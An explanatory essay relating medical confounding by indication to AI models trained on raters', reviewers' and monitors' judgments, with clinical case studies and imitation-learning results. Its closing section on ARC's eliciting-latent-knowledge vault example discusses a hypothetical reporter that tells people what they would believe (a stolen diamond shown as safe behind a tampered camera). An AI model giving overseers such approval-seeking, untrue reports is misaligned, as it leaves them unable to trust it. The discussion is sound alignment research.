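# When a model learns to predict the overseer's judgment instead of the outcome

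## Confounding by indication and training on human judgment

Confounding by indication is a bias that can arise when medical researchers compare patients who received a treatment with patients who did not. Doctors choose treatments based on what they expect to happen to each patient, so the two groups differ in their prospects before treatment begins. A closely similar problem arises in AI. Developers train many AI systems on records of decisions by an overseer, meaning whoever or whatever judges the system's work, such as a rater who prefers one answer to another, a reviewer who stops an action, or an automated grader. These records reflect what the overseer believed, so a model can fit them by predicting that belief, even where the developer wanted it to predict the outcome, meaning what actually happened or what is true.

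### A drug that halves deaths and looks harmful

A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 patients with the same disease, 400 with severe cases and 600 with mild ones. Without treatment, 40% of the severe patients and 5% of the mild ones would die. A drug halves the risk in both groups, to 20% and 2.5%. The doctors prioritize the patients who need it most, giving it to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones.

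| | Given the drug | Deaths | Not given the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 320 | 64 | 80 | 32 |
| Mild | 120 | 3 | 480 | 24 |
| All | 440 | 67 (15.2%) | 560 | 56 (10.0%) |

An analyst who has only the bottom row will conclude that the drug raises the risk of death by about half. The totals are misleading because 73% of the treated patients had severe disease, against 14% of the untreated. If the doctors had withheld the drug from the 440 people who got it, 134 of them (about 30%) would have died. Without the drug, the treated group's death rate would therefore have been about 20 percentage points higher than the untreated group's. The drug lowered it by about 15 points, so the analyst sees only the remaining difference of about 5 points.

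So the estimated effect has the wrong sign. If the hospital acted on it and stopped using the drug, deaths would rise from 123 to 190.

Suppose a developer trains a model to predict deaths using only whether each patient received the drug. It will learn to assign a risk of 15.2% to treated patients and 10% to the rest. These forecasts are correct, because treated patients in this hospital do die more often. The model has no data on severity, but the prescription reflects the doctors' opinion about severity, which is enough to rank the two groups correctly. The ranking holds only while the doctors keep prescribing in the same way. If the hospital began to assign the drug by coin toss, about 9.5% of treated patients and 19% of untreated patients would die, and the model would rank the two groups in the wrong order.

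### The same bias in real records

*Target Trial Emulation in Observational Research* (Baumeister, Leiva‐Escobar and colleagues, 2026) defines confounding by indication as confounding in which the clinical reason for a treatment is also a prognostic factor for the outcome. *How to compare instrumental variable and conventional regression analyses using negative controls* (Davies, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) shows it in a diagram, with an arrow from the prescription to the outcome and arrows from a third factor to both. If the records measure that third factor well, an analyst can compare patients who are similar on it, as the "severe" and "mild" rows of the table do. The standard adjustments can still give a biased answer if the records measure it badly or not at all.

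Digoxin, a heart drug that chemists first isolated from foxglove, is a real case. Ziff, Lane and colleagues (2015), in *Safety and efficacy of digoxin*, reviewed 52 studies covering 621,845 patients. In the 28 studies that gave raw counts, 26.0% of patients on digoxin died, against 18.8% of the others. But doctors learn in their training to use digoxin in sicker patients, and the records bear this out. Patients on the drug were on average 2.4 years older, had weaker hearts and took more diuretics. The apparent harm shrank as the comparisons became fairer:

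| Type of analysis | Risk of death on digoxin, relative to control |
|---|---|
| Observational, unadjusted | 1.76 |
| Observational, adjusted for recorded differences | 1.61 |
| Observational, matched on propensity | 1.18 |
| Randomized trials | 0.99 |

Propensity here means the estimated probability that a patient would receive the drug, given their records. Matching on propensity pairs patients who received the drug with untreated patients who looked equally likely to get it.

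The fall from 1.76 to 0.99 somewhat overstates the bias, because all seven trials enrolled people with heart failure, while the observational studies covered a wider range of patients. Among observational studies limited to patients with heart failure or atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), the unadjusted ratio was 1.33, which is a better starting point for the comparison. Newer trials support the randomized result. *Digoxin Revisited* (Saad, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) describes a pooled analysis of three trials, including one of the related drug digitoxin, with 9,013 patients in total. The analysis found no significant effect on deaths (a hazard ratio of 0.97) and fewer episodes of worsening heart failure.

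Statistical adjustment did not settle whether digoxin was safe. Ziff and colleagues point to three analyses of data from a single trial in which doctors had prescribed digoxin without randomization. The analyses reached different conclusions about the drug's safety. Amid this confusion, guideline writers downgraded digoxin for atrial fibrillation.

Confounding by indication is hard to remove, or even to measure, because its size depends on the prognosis that one professional expects for one patient. Langan, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) explain this in *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*, which presents the RECORD-PE reporting guidelines for drug studies that use routine health records, and they note that the bias has been called "intractable". A doctor may prescribe a drug after noticing that a patient has gone grey in the face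 or has stopped finishing meals. The database will include the prescription but may not include what the doctor noticed. Even ordinary measures of severity are often missing, and *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, a guide for junior researchers, lists disease severity among the things that routine data may capture incompletely.

In a scoping review, *Bias in pharmacoepidemiologic studies using secondary health care databases*, 38 of 117 articles mentioned confounding by indication, more than mentioned any other subtype of confounding. Epidemiologists have developed ways to address it without measuring the doctor's belief, such as comparing patients who got different drugs for the same complaint, using differences in doctors' prescribing habits, and looking for associations where no causal effect is possible.

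### How judgments become training signals

The most familiar training data of this kind are preference data. A language model produces two responses to a prompt, a rater says which is better, and the developer stores the prompt, both responses and the choice. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that developers collect these data because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Some interfaces let raters say how strongly they prefer a response, on a scale of five or eight steps, though developers commonly reduce this to a plain choice before training. Lambert also points out that the chosen response is often not correct, because the rater only has to prefer it to the alternative, and both may be wrong.

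Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. For responses *a* and *b* to the same prompt, with scores *r(a)* and *r(b)*, it reads:

P(rater prefers *a* to *b*) = σ(*r(a)* − *r(b)*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the probability to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)) over all the pairs. This penalty is about 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points and about 2.13 when it trails by two, so the model changes most where its scores conflict with the raters' choices. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the penalty,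 so a high score does not by itself mean that a response is good.

No term in the formula stands for correctness. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) illustrates this, although it is not the paper's main concern. The paper treats reward modeling as a problem of causal inference, in which the texts a rater reads are the treatment and the rater's choice is the outcome. It then sets out conditions under which a developer could learn how raters would choose between texts they have not been shown. A reward model that met all of those conditions would still be a model of raters' choices, so it would not penalize a subtle bug that raters cannot spot.

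In reinforcement learning, the language model writes many responses, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a reward model, or another language model that the developer has instructed to act as judge. In mathematics and programming, it may be a mechanical check, such as whether the final answer matches a known solution. Lambert calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Checking against a known solution comes close to measuring the outcome, while a reward model's score is a prediction of what raters would have said. Training on that score pushes the language model toward whatever earns a high one, including responses that raters would like but should not.

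Oversight data consist of the flags, approvals, stops and corrections that people or automated monitors produce when they supervise AI agents. These agents are systems that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files or running programs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists several forms of supervision: checkpoints where an agent must wait for approval, live monitoring, review of actions in batches, and oversight with the help of other AI systems. Because nobody can approve every step of a long task, it recommends matching human intervention to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action, and relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable.

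This policy is sensible, but it introduces confounding by indication into the logs. Reviewers will look hardest at the actions that someone already expected to go wrong, just as the doctors gave the drug to the patients they expected to die. An analyst who compared reviewed actions with unreviewed ones might well find more harm among the reviewed ones and could wrongly blame the review.

The logs are also an imperfect record of what reviewers think. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated permission requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. It found that the amount of oversight varied with trust and time pressure as well as with risk. It also recommends that tools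 let users who deny an action say whether they mean to rule out the whole approach, since the denial alone doesn't make this clear. "Approved" and "denied" are therefore imperfect training labels for "safe" and "unsafe".

### Notation, and four routes into the data

Five variables describe all of these situations. *X* is the case as recorded, *B* is the overseer's belief about the outcome, *D* is the decision, *L* is the label in the training data, and *Y* is the outcome.

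| | Hospital | Preference data | Oversight of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X* | The patient's recorded details | The prompt and the two responses | The proposed action and its context |
| *B* | The prognosis the doctor expects | Which response the rater thinks is better | Whether the reviewer thinks the action is safe |
| *D* | To give the drug or not | Which response to pick | To approve, stop or correct |
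| *L* | A risk rating, or a record of death | The stored choice | "Approved" or "flagged" |
| *Y* | Whether the patient dies | Whether the response is in fact correct | Whether the action does harm |

The overseer forms *B* from *X* and often from information that is never recorded, and *B* then guides *D*. Because the facts behind *B* also influence *Y*, the decision *D* can predict the outcome *Y* even where it has no effect on it. *D* and *L* nearly coincide in preference data, where the rater's choice is itself the label, but they can differ greatly in a hospital.

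Judgment can enter a training set by four routes:

1. The inputs contain *D*. This is the model that predicts deaths from prescriptions. Its target is the true outcome, yet much of its accuracy may come from the doctors.
2. The label *L* records *B* rather than *Y*. A developer might train on the doctor's rating of "high risk" because deaths are rare or slow to appear, or on a rater's verdict that a program works when nobody has run it. A model that fits such labels perfectly also reproduces the overseer's mistakes.
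3. The rater's purpose shapes both the prompt and the label. This can happen when people write their own prompts and then rate the replies. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask about niche topics, which draw replies full of jargon, and the same experts tend to like detailed replies of that sort.
4. *D* determines whether anyone sees *Y*, or changes it. When a reviewer stops an agent from deleting a folder, nobody finds out whether the deletion would have done harm. When a doctor's treatment saves a patient, the records show a survivor, and a model may take patients like that one to be at low risk.

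One dataset can have several of these problems, and they need different remedies. Removing the prescription from the inputs would stop a model from using it as a proxy for the doctors' opinion, but it wouldn't help a model trained to predict the doctors' risk rating. Better labels would help the second model, but no labeler can supply the result of an action that a reviewer prevented.

All of this assumes an outcome that exists apart from the judgment, and sometimes there is none. Lambert prints two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish and contrasts choosing the better one with asking who the president of the United States is, which has a clear right answer. If a developer wants a model to write poems that a particular reader enjoys, the reader's judgment is the proper target, and the model succeeds by learning to predict it. The label can still differ from the reader's judgment,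 since a tired or hurried reader may choose carelessly. Many requests also involve both taste and fact. Someone who asks a chatbot about the dose of a medicine wants a reply that is easy to read and gives the right number, but a single preference label doesn't separate the two.

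## Inputs that already contain the expert's decision

The prescription in the drug example is one of many entries in hospital records that reflect a doctor's opinion. A worried doctor orders a blood test, starts an antibiotic or asks for a scan, and the record system stores each step and its time. A model trained on these entries can predict outcomes well by detecting the doctor's worry, even if it has learned little about the disease.

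### Blood tests at four in the morning

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how informative such traces are. They tried to predict three-year survival for 669,452 patients from two Boston hospitals, using 272 kinds of laboratory test. Whether a test had been ordered was associated with survival for 233 of the 272. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing of the order (its hour, its day and the gap since the last test of the same kind) predicted survival better than the result did.

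The white blood cell count, which doctors use to look for infection among other things, shows how this happens:

| When the patient had the count | Result | Alive three years later |
|---|---|---|
| At 4 am | Normal | 85.4% |
| At 4 pm | Too low | 93.0% |
| At 4 pm | Too high | 91.4% |
| Less than a day after the previous count | Normal | 78.9% |
| A year or more after the previous count | Too low | 97.4% |
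| A year or more after the previous count | Too high | 95.3% |

Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so a test at 4 am suggests that somebody was concerned, whatever the result. The hour itself doesn't affect the patient's health. Early-morning tests are also more likely to come from inpatients, but that explained only some of the pattern. Each model in the study used only one test and the patient's age, sex and race, so a model with the whole record might depend less on timing.

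In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) examined how well a model could perform using traces of this kind. They distinguished data that a clinician's choice creates, such as an order for a non-routine test, from data that reflect the patient's body, such as the result. Hospital billing charges record the orders but contain no results, vital signs or notes. They trained models on first-day charges from 42.9 million stays at 973 US hospitals, along with demographic and admission details, and compared the models' accuracy with that of published models that had used full records.

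| Outcome | Charges and admission details | Published models, full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Prolonged stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The figures are AUROCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve). An AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one who did not. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

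The two columns come from different patients. The published models had a full 24 hours of data and their developers had tuned them to two hospitals, while the charges model might have only 30 minutes of data on someone who arrived at 11:30 pm. These disadvantages make its accuracy more impressive. But its inputs included age and type of admission, which don't reflect anyone's suspicion, and Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues found that demographic and provider details alone captured most of the signal. Similar scores also don't prove that the full-record models relied on doctors' orders. One model might learn from the order for a heart-damage test and another from its result, and both might rank patients about equally well.

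The researchers propose their figures as a minimum standard that a model should beat before anyone claims it can guide decisions about individual patients. But to find out what a particular model relies on, someone has to remove the traces of the expert's decision from its inputs.

### A sepsis model before and after doctors act

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, did this for the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used product from the medical-records company Epic Systems. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The model gives every hospital patient a risk score every 20 minutes, and its first version used antibiotics as a predictor. The study covered 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis.

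Researchers had usually tested such models on scores from before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. But in 85% of the septic stays, clinicians had already ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate (a chemical that can build up in the blood during sepsis), which suggested they suspected sepsis. Kamran and colleagues therefore added a stricter test that counted only scores from before the first of these orders.

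| Scores counted | AUROC | Septic stays that the model flagged | Flagged stays that had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the formal criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said the team suspected some of the model's inputs encode, "perhaps unintentionally", clinicians' suspicion that a patient has sepsis.

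That is probably only part of the explanation. Predicting earlier is harder for any model, because there are fewer data on the patient, who may not yet be very ill. To allow for this, the team built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That drop of 0.09 is a little over half of the 0.15 that Epic's model lost over the same interval, so perhaps that much of Epic's loss would have happened without any leak.

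Epic disputed the implication that its model was of little use. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, a spokesperson pointed to other organizations that had used the model with different workflows and published benefits for patients. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reported less favorable evidence from 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments, where the first version of the model alerted staff a median of 0 minutes before sepsis.

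Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and it has done much better on the same kind of test. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the systems before patients met the formal criteria for sepsis, and from 0.80 to 0.90 before the first sign that clinicians had recognized it. When the model was right, its score typically crossed the alert threshold 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians recognized sepsis, depending on the health system.

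Wong and colleagues list the use of antibiotics as predictors among the possible causes of the first version's weakness. It is hard to say how much that mattered, because Epic also changed the type of model and began training it on each hospital system's own patients. The new version still uses medication records, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026).

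Dutta and colleagues ran the new version silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, so its scores could not influence what doctors ordered. Under the definition of sepsis that Epic had used in training, accuracy did not drop when they counted only scores from before blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. When they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. But another measure, which depends on how common sepsis is among the cases, rose. That suggests the restriction also changed the mix of patients, which makes the fall hard to interpret.

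Results also depend on the scoring method, and these studies usually judge a hospital stay by its highest score. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an AUROC of 0.86 for the new version with this method, but only 0.62 when they judged each prediction separately. Wong and colleagues' definition of sepsis also required a doctor to have ordered a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody suspected could not count as a case.

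### Codes that arrive after the outcome

Some inputs reveal more than a doctor's suspicion, because staff record them after the outcome is known. Hospitals describe each stay with standard diagnostic codes, mainly for billing, and finalize them after the patient has left or died. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict death in hospital from these codes alone, using 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital. Their best model reached an AUROC of 0.976, higher than those of published models that also used many other inputs.

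The codes for brain death, cardiac arrest and palliative care were among the strongest predictors in that model. Brain death is nearly the same as the outcome, and the palliative care code usually reflects a decision by people who already expected the patient to die. Neither code would have been in the record early enough for a useful warning. One of the other models relied on the code for a superficial injury to the cornea. The researchers suggest that clinicians document such minor conditions when a patient is fairly stable.

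The documentation for MIMIC warns against using a stay's codes to predict events during that stay. Ramadan and colleagues found that 37 of 92 published models for such events did so anyway. The count doesn't show how much each model's results were inflated, since some codes describe long-standing conditions, such as diabetes, that doctors knew about from the start.

Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, criticized a model meant to predict new cases of high blood pressure in the coming year. Five of its six most important inputs were drugs for high blood pressure, and the patients who took them may well have already had the condition without a diagnosis on file. They also ran a small test on a model that predicted which COVID-19 patients would enter intensive care. When they removed mechanical ventilation as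 an input, because it usually starts after a patient enters intensive care, the AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64.

### Why an extra input can make an imitator worse

A late or redundant forecast may do little harm while doctors still make the decisions, but the same fault is more dangerous when the model replaces the expert. In imitation learning, a developer records an expert at work, such as a person driving a car, and trains a model to predict the expert's action from what the expert could see. The model then acts on its own predictions.

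*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration. One model learns to drive from images that show both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A second model gets the same images with the dashboard hidden. Both predict the driver's actions well in training, but only the second can drive, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

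An invented example shows why training favors the light. Suppose a recording has 1,000 moments, and the driver brakes five times for 20 moments each. The light at each moment shows whether the driver was braking one moment earlier. A model that brakes whenever the light is on will match the driver at 990 moments, missing only the five when the driver starts to brake and the five when the driver stops. A model that watches the road and is right 97% of the time will match the driver at 970 moments, so it scores worse. But on the road, the light responds to the model's own braking. The light is off at the start, so the first model doesn't brake, and the light stays off. A longer recording of the same kind of driving would not help, because following the light would still be right 99% of the time.

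Ordinary training estimates P(*A* | *X*), the probability of the expert's action *A* when the inputs are observed to be *X*. An imitator needs P(*A* | do(*X*)), the probability of that action if someone set the inputs to *X*. The two differ for the brake light, because switching it on by hand would not make a driver brake.

To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the inputs in several simulated tasks and video games. The models with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or failed completely. In the game Pong, the model with the extra input predicted the expert's moves better and played worse. They also reprint results by other researchers from a driving simulation in *Grand Theft Auto V*, where one model received the car's past positions and another did not:

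| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied widely, but the model with less information did better on all three measures of actual driving. A developer who looked only at prediction error would have chosen the model with more information.

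As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues trained a single network to act under every choice of which inputs to ignore. With *n* inputs there are 2^*n* such choices, or 1,024 for ten inputs. They then chose among these versions either by letting them act and comparing the rewards, or by asking the expert what to do in situations where the versions disagreed most. The second approach needed far fewer questions than DAgger, the usual method, which repeatedly asks the expert about situations the imitator reaches.

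Later researchers looked for remedies that need less help. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with imitators that see a history of observations and learn to repeat the expert's last action. Because its method targets that one shortcut, it can work from recorded demonstrations alone. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues vary a task's starting state and use the results to decide which inputs to hide. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influences the expert, though they tested it only on two simple control problems.

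The problem remains unsolved. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists newer examples, including general-purpose robot models that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. It reports that each case has needed either its own fix or costly questions to an expert, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one case works on another. It adds that some researchers reject the causal explanation and attribute the failures to feedback, in which an imitator's own actions lead it into situations unlike its training data. The two explanations are compatible in the braking example, because the model's reliance on the light does no harm until its own actions control the light.

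### When an expert's concern is worth passing on

The designers of an early warning system called CONCERN deliberately use the expert's behavior, which has so far appeared as a contaminant. Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues (2021) explain in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* that nurses often notice a patient getting worse before the vital signs change, and write down their concerns, but other staff rarely look at what they wrote. CONCERN looks for signs of that concern in how often nurses take vital signs and whether they do so at unusual hours, and ignores the readings themselves. It also uses comments that nurses add to a reading, scheduled drugs that they withhold, and topics in their notes.

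Rossetti and colleagues compared CONCERN with two standard scores based on vital signs. A high CONCERN score predicted events such as cardiac arrest or emergency transfer to intensive care 48 hours ahead about as strongly as high scores on the other two predicted them 6 hours ahead.

Researchers later tested the system in a cluster-randomized trial, which assigned whole hospital units, rather than individual patients, to use it or not. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the trial covered 74 units in two health systems and about 60,000 admissions. In the units that used CONCERN, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the other units, or about one fewer death per 250 patients. Patients in the CONCERN units also had shorter stays.

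The trial is stronger evidence than any AUROC because it measured what happened to patients. It did not separate the benefit of the nurses' signals from the benefit of giving each team a regular score to discuss. Still, it shows that a model can be useful even if it draws on what staff already believe.

The usefulness of the prediction depends on who receives it. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti describes the aim as making nurses' "expert instincts visible to the entire care team". A physician who has not read the nurse's notes learns something new from the score, but a sepsis alert triggered by a doctor's own blood culture order gives that doctor no new information.

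An alert triggered by the doctor's own order can also mislead. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 20% chance of sepsis and orders a culture, which triggers an alert. Alerts are four times as common among patients with sepsis as among the rest. A doctor who treats the alert as independent evidence will multiply the odds of 1 to 4 by four and arrive at a 50% chance. If the alert depended only on the order, the chance is still 20%, and the doctor has counted the same suspicion twice. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a test comes back normal and the doctor rules out the disease, but the model still rates the patient as high risk because of the original order.

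The same researchers point to uses where this matters little. A hospital manager planning staffing for a whole building can benefit from a summary of what doctors think about their patients. A model that predicts from doctors' actions could also run alongside one that reads scans directly, and a disagreement between the two would be a reason to look again.

These systems depend on experts continuing to form their own opinions. If nurses came to trust the CONCERN score and checked on patients only when it rose, the behavior that drives the score would start to disappear.

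### Freezing the inputs before the first decision

A developer can check for this problem with records that already exist:

1. Decide who will use the prediction and what they will use it for.
2. In each record, find the first action which shows that this person already suspected the outcome.
3. Remove everything that entered the record from that action onward.
4. Measure the model's accuracy on what remains, and compare it with a model that never sees the expert's decisions.

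The first step determines where to cut off the inputs. For a sepsis alert meant for doctors, the cutoff comes before the doctor's first order. For CONCERN, it comes before the physician responds, and the nurses' entries stay in because the system is meant to pass them on.

Cutting off the input data at the formal diagnosis would be too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose to start 7.0 hours before the patient met the formal definition of sepsis.

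For the third step, Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time when the system stored each entry, since other timestamps can mislead. For example, staff add the "present on admission" flag to a condition after assigning the diagnostic codes, although its name suggests early information. The comparison in the fourth step matters because an earlier cutoff lowers accuracy even for a model that ignores doctors' orders, as it did for the simple model at Michigan.

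Patients who never prompted an order have no first decision to use as a cutoff, so the analyst has to choose a comparable one. If their scores count until discharge and each stay is judged by its highest score, these patients have more chances to reach a high score, and the model will look worse than it is.

The test can also pass a model that relies on earlier signs of the doctor's judgment. A doctor may worry about a patient for an hour before ordering anything, and during that hour the worry may lead to more frequent checks or a move to a bed near the nurses' station.

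Developers could apply the same test to a monitor trained on logs of AI agents. They would cut each log just before a reviewer first paused the agent, asked it a question or opened the file it was editing, then check whether the monitor could still pick out the harmful actions. If it succeeded only on the uncut logs, it would mostly be detecting the reviewer's suspicion.

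## Labels that record a judgment rather than an outcome

If the labels are opinions, such as doctors' risk ratings, raters' choices or reviewers' flags, the model will learn to predict opinions, no matter how early developers cut off its inputs.

### Why the best fit copies the overseers' mistakes

With the usual training methods, the best-fitting model predicts E[*L* | *X*], the average label among cases that look alike. The gap between this average and the truth depends on the kind of mistake the overseers make.

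Suppose raters check whether programs work, and one time in five they press the wrong button at random. About 80% of working programs and 20% of broken ones will be labeled "works". A model that can tell the two kinds apart will learn to score them 0.8 and 0.2, so a cutoff of 0.5 will sort them correctly. Enough data averages out random mistakes like these, but not mistakes that raters share. If nearly every rater approves programs that crash only on 29 February, nearly all such programs will be labeled "works", and more data will only make the model more confident that they work.

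In a hypothetical case, overseers label 1,000 answers as good or bad. They judge 900 correctly but approve the other 100, which each have a hidden fault. One model has learned to perfectly predict the overseers' judgment, and another the outcome.

| | Labels matched | Answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Model that predicts the judgment | 1,000 | 900 |
| Model that predicts the outcome | 900 | 1,000 |

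Training uses only the labels, so it favors the model that predicts the judgment. A test on new answers would also favor that model if the same overseers supplied the labels. It would score 100%, while the better model, which predicts the outcome, would score 90%.

A few corrections won't reverse this. Each time the developer finds a hidden fault and corrects the label, the outcome model matches one more label and the judgment model one fewer. The two models match the same number of labels after 50 corrections, and finding that many faults by checking answers at random would take about 500 checks. Giving checked answers more weight in training reduces the number of checks needed. After 100 random checks, the judgment model would fail to match about 10 corrected labels and the outcome model about 90 uncorrected ones, so each checked answer would have to count more than nine times as much as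 an unchecked one for the outcome model to fit better.

The overseers' error rate is therefore a poor guide to how much their errors harm the model. *SIMIT* (2026), which describes a way for models that handle images and text to improve themselves during use, measures how far the errors in the labels coincide with errors the model already makes. Label errors unrelated to the input leave the best solution unchanged even at substantial rates, while errors concentrated on the model's own mistakes reinforce those mistakes. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), which studies how to choose between imperfect supervisors, finds that a supervisor's value depends on how its errors interact with the way the student model learns. A set of trusted labels can reveal this value, but unlabeled data cannot. That paper's theory covers only simple linear learners, and all its experiments used synthetic data.

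### The vault and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI safety, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argued that a developer may not avoid the problem even by using only cases that people judge correctly. Their argument uses an imaginary vault.

An AI system protects a diamond in a vault by operating locks, traps and other machinery. Part of the system, the predictor, takes the vault camera's video so far and a proposed plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. People say which predicted videos look good, and the system carries out the plans that lead to them. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while a tampered camera still shows it in place. People would approve that video, even though the predictor probably had to infer that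 someone would tamper with the camera in order to predict it correctly.

The developers want that information, so they add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on simple situations where people are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer truthfully in situations people can't follow.

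Two very different reporters would pass this training. The "direct translator" translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

| Situation | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in plain view | Safe | Safe | Safe |
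| A thief takes it in plain view | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it behind a tampered camera | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

If the training data include even a few cases like the one in the bottom row, the human simulator fits them better, just as the judgment model did in the example of the 1,000 answers. Christiano and his co-authors write that if it takes 10,000 examples to train an honest reporter, the error rate in the labels has to be well below 1 in 10,000. To achieve this, they suggest penalizing an answer only when a person is confident that it is wrong, training another AI system to point out how a label might be mistaken, and rechecking the few examples that most influence the reporter's answers.

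They consider these errors the more manageable part of the problem. Without the bottom row, the two reporters give identical answers throughout training, so the labels don't favor either one.

Christiano and colleagues then consider three ways to collect better labels:

- *Ask the person who did the tampering.* Someone operates the vault, tries to fool the other people watching, and then labels the result. Perhaps the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9 while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A simulator of that observer would fail. But a reporter that checked all 100 would pass, and it would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.
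- *Use AI assistants to improve people's understanding.* The labels then cover harder cases, but a reporter could simulate the better-informed people. The predictor might still know things that the assistants could not discover and explain at a similar cost.
- *Have people adopt the best predictive model that a computer can find.* That model may have no part that corresponds to "diamond", which would leave people unable to use it to answer the question.

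In the first two cases, better labels extend the range of situations that people understand, but a simulator of the better-informed labeler fits the new labels as well as the direct translator does. This is a worst-case argument, because ARC rejects a training method if it can describe one plausible situation, however unlikely, in which the method fails. The paper calls it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly.

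### Whether modeling the human is simpler

If both reporters fit the labels, the result depends on which kind of solution training tends to find, and many training methods favor simpler ones. This seems at first to favor the direct translator, because it only has to map the predictor's concepts to human ones, while a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason.

However, the dictionary may grow with the predictor, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. If the predictor represents the room as a collection of atoms, even "How many people are here?" requires a long translation. Christiano and his co-authors argue that simulating the human becomes the simpler solution once the predictor is large enough. The predictor may also already contain a model of human behavior, which a reporter could reuse.

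*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, an essay on ARC's problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), argues, however, that with perfect labels, "figure out the answer" is a simpler aim than "predict what humans think", because a model that predicts human opinions has to learn to reason as humans do and then also attribute the conclusion to them. The essay concedes that real labels contain human biases, and that the more apparent these biases are, the more likely a model is to learn to predict opinions.

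The essay instead sees the main difficulty as a reporter that learns to do its own reasoning from the video without using the predictor's knowledge. Such a reporter would fail on hard questions for lack of ability, even if its training had not taught it to please people. The essay agrees with ARC that this reporter may be much simpler than a translator for a very large predictor. So the two disagree less about the risk than about how to describe it, and neither measures how complex the two solutions would be in a real network.

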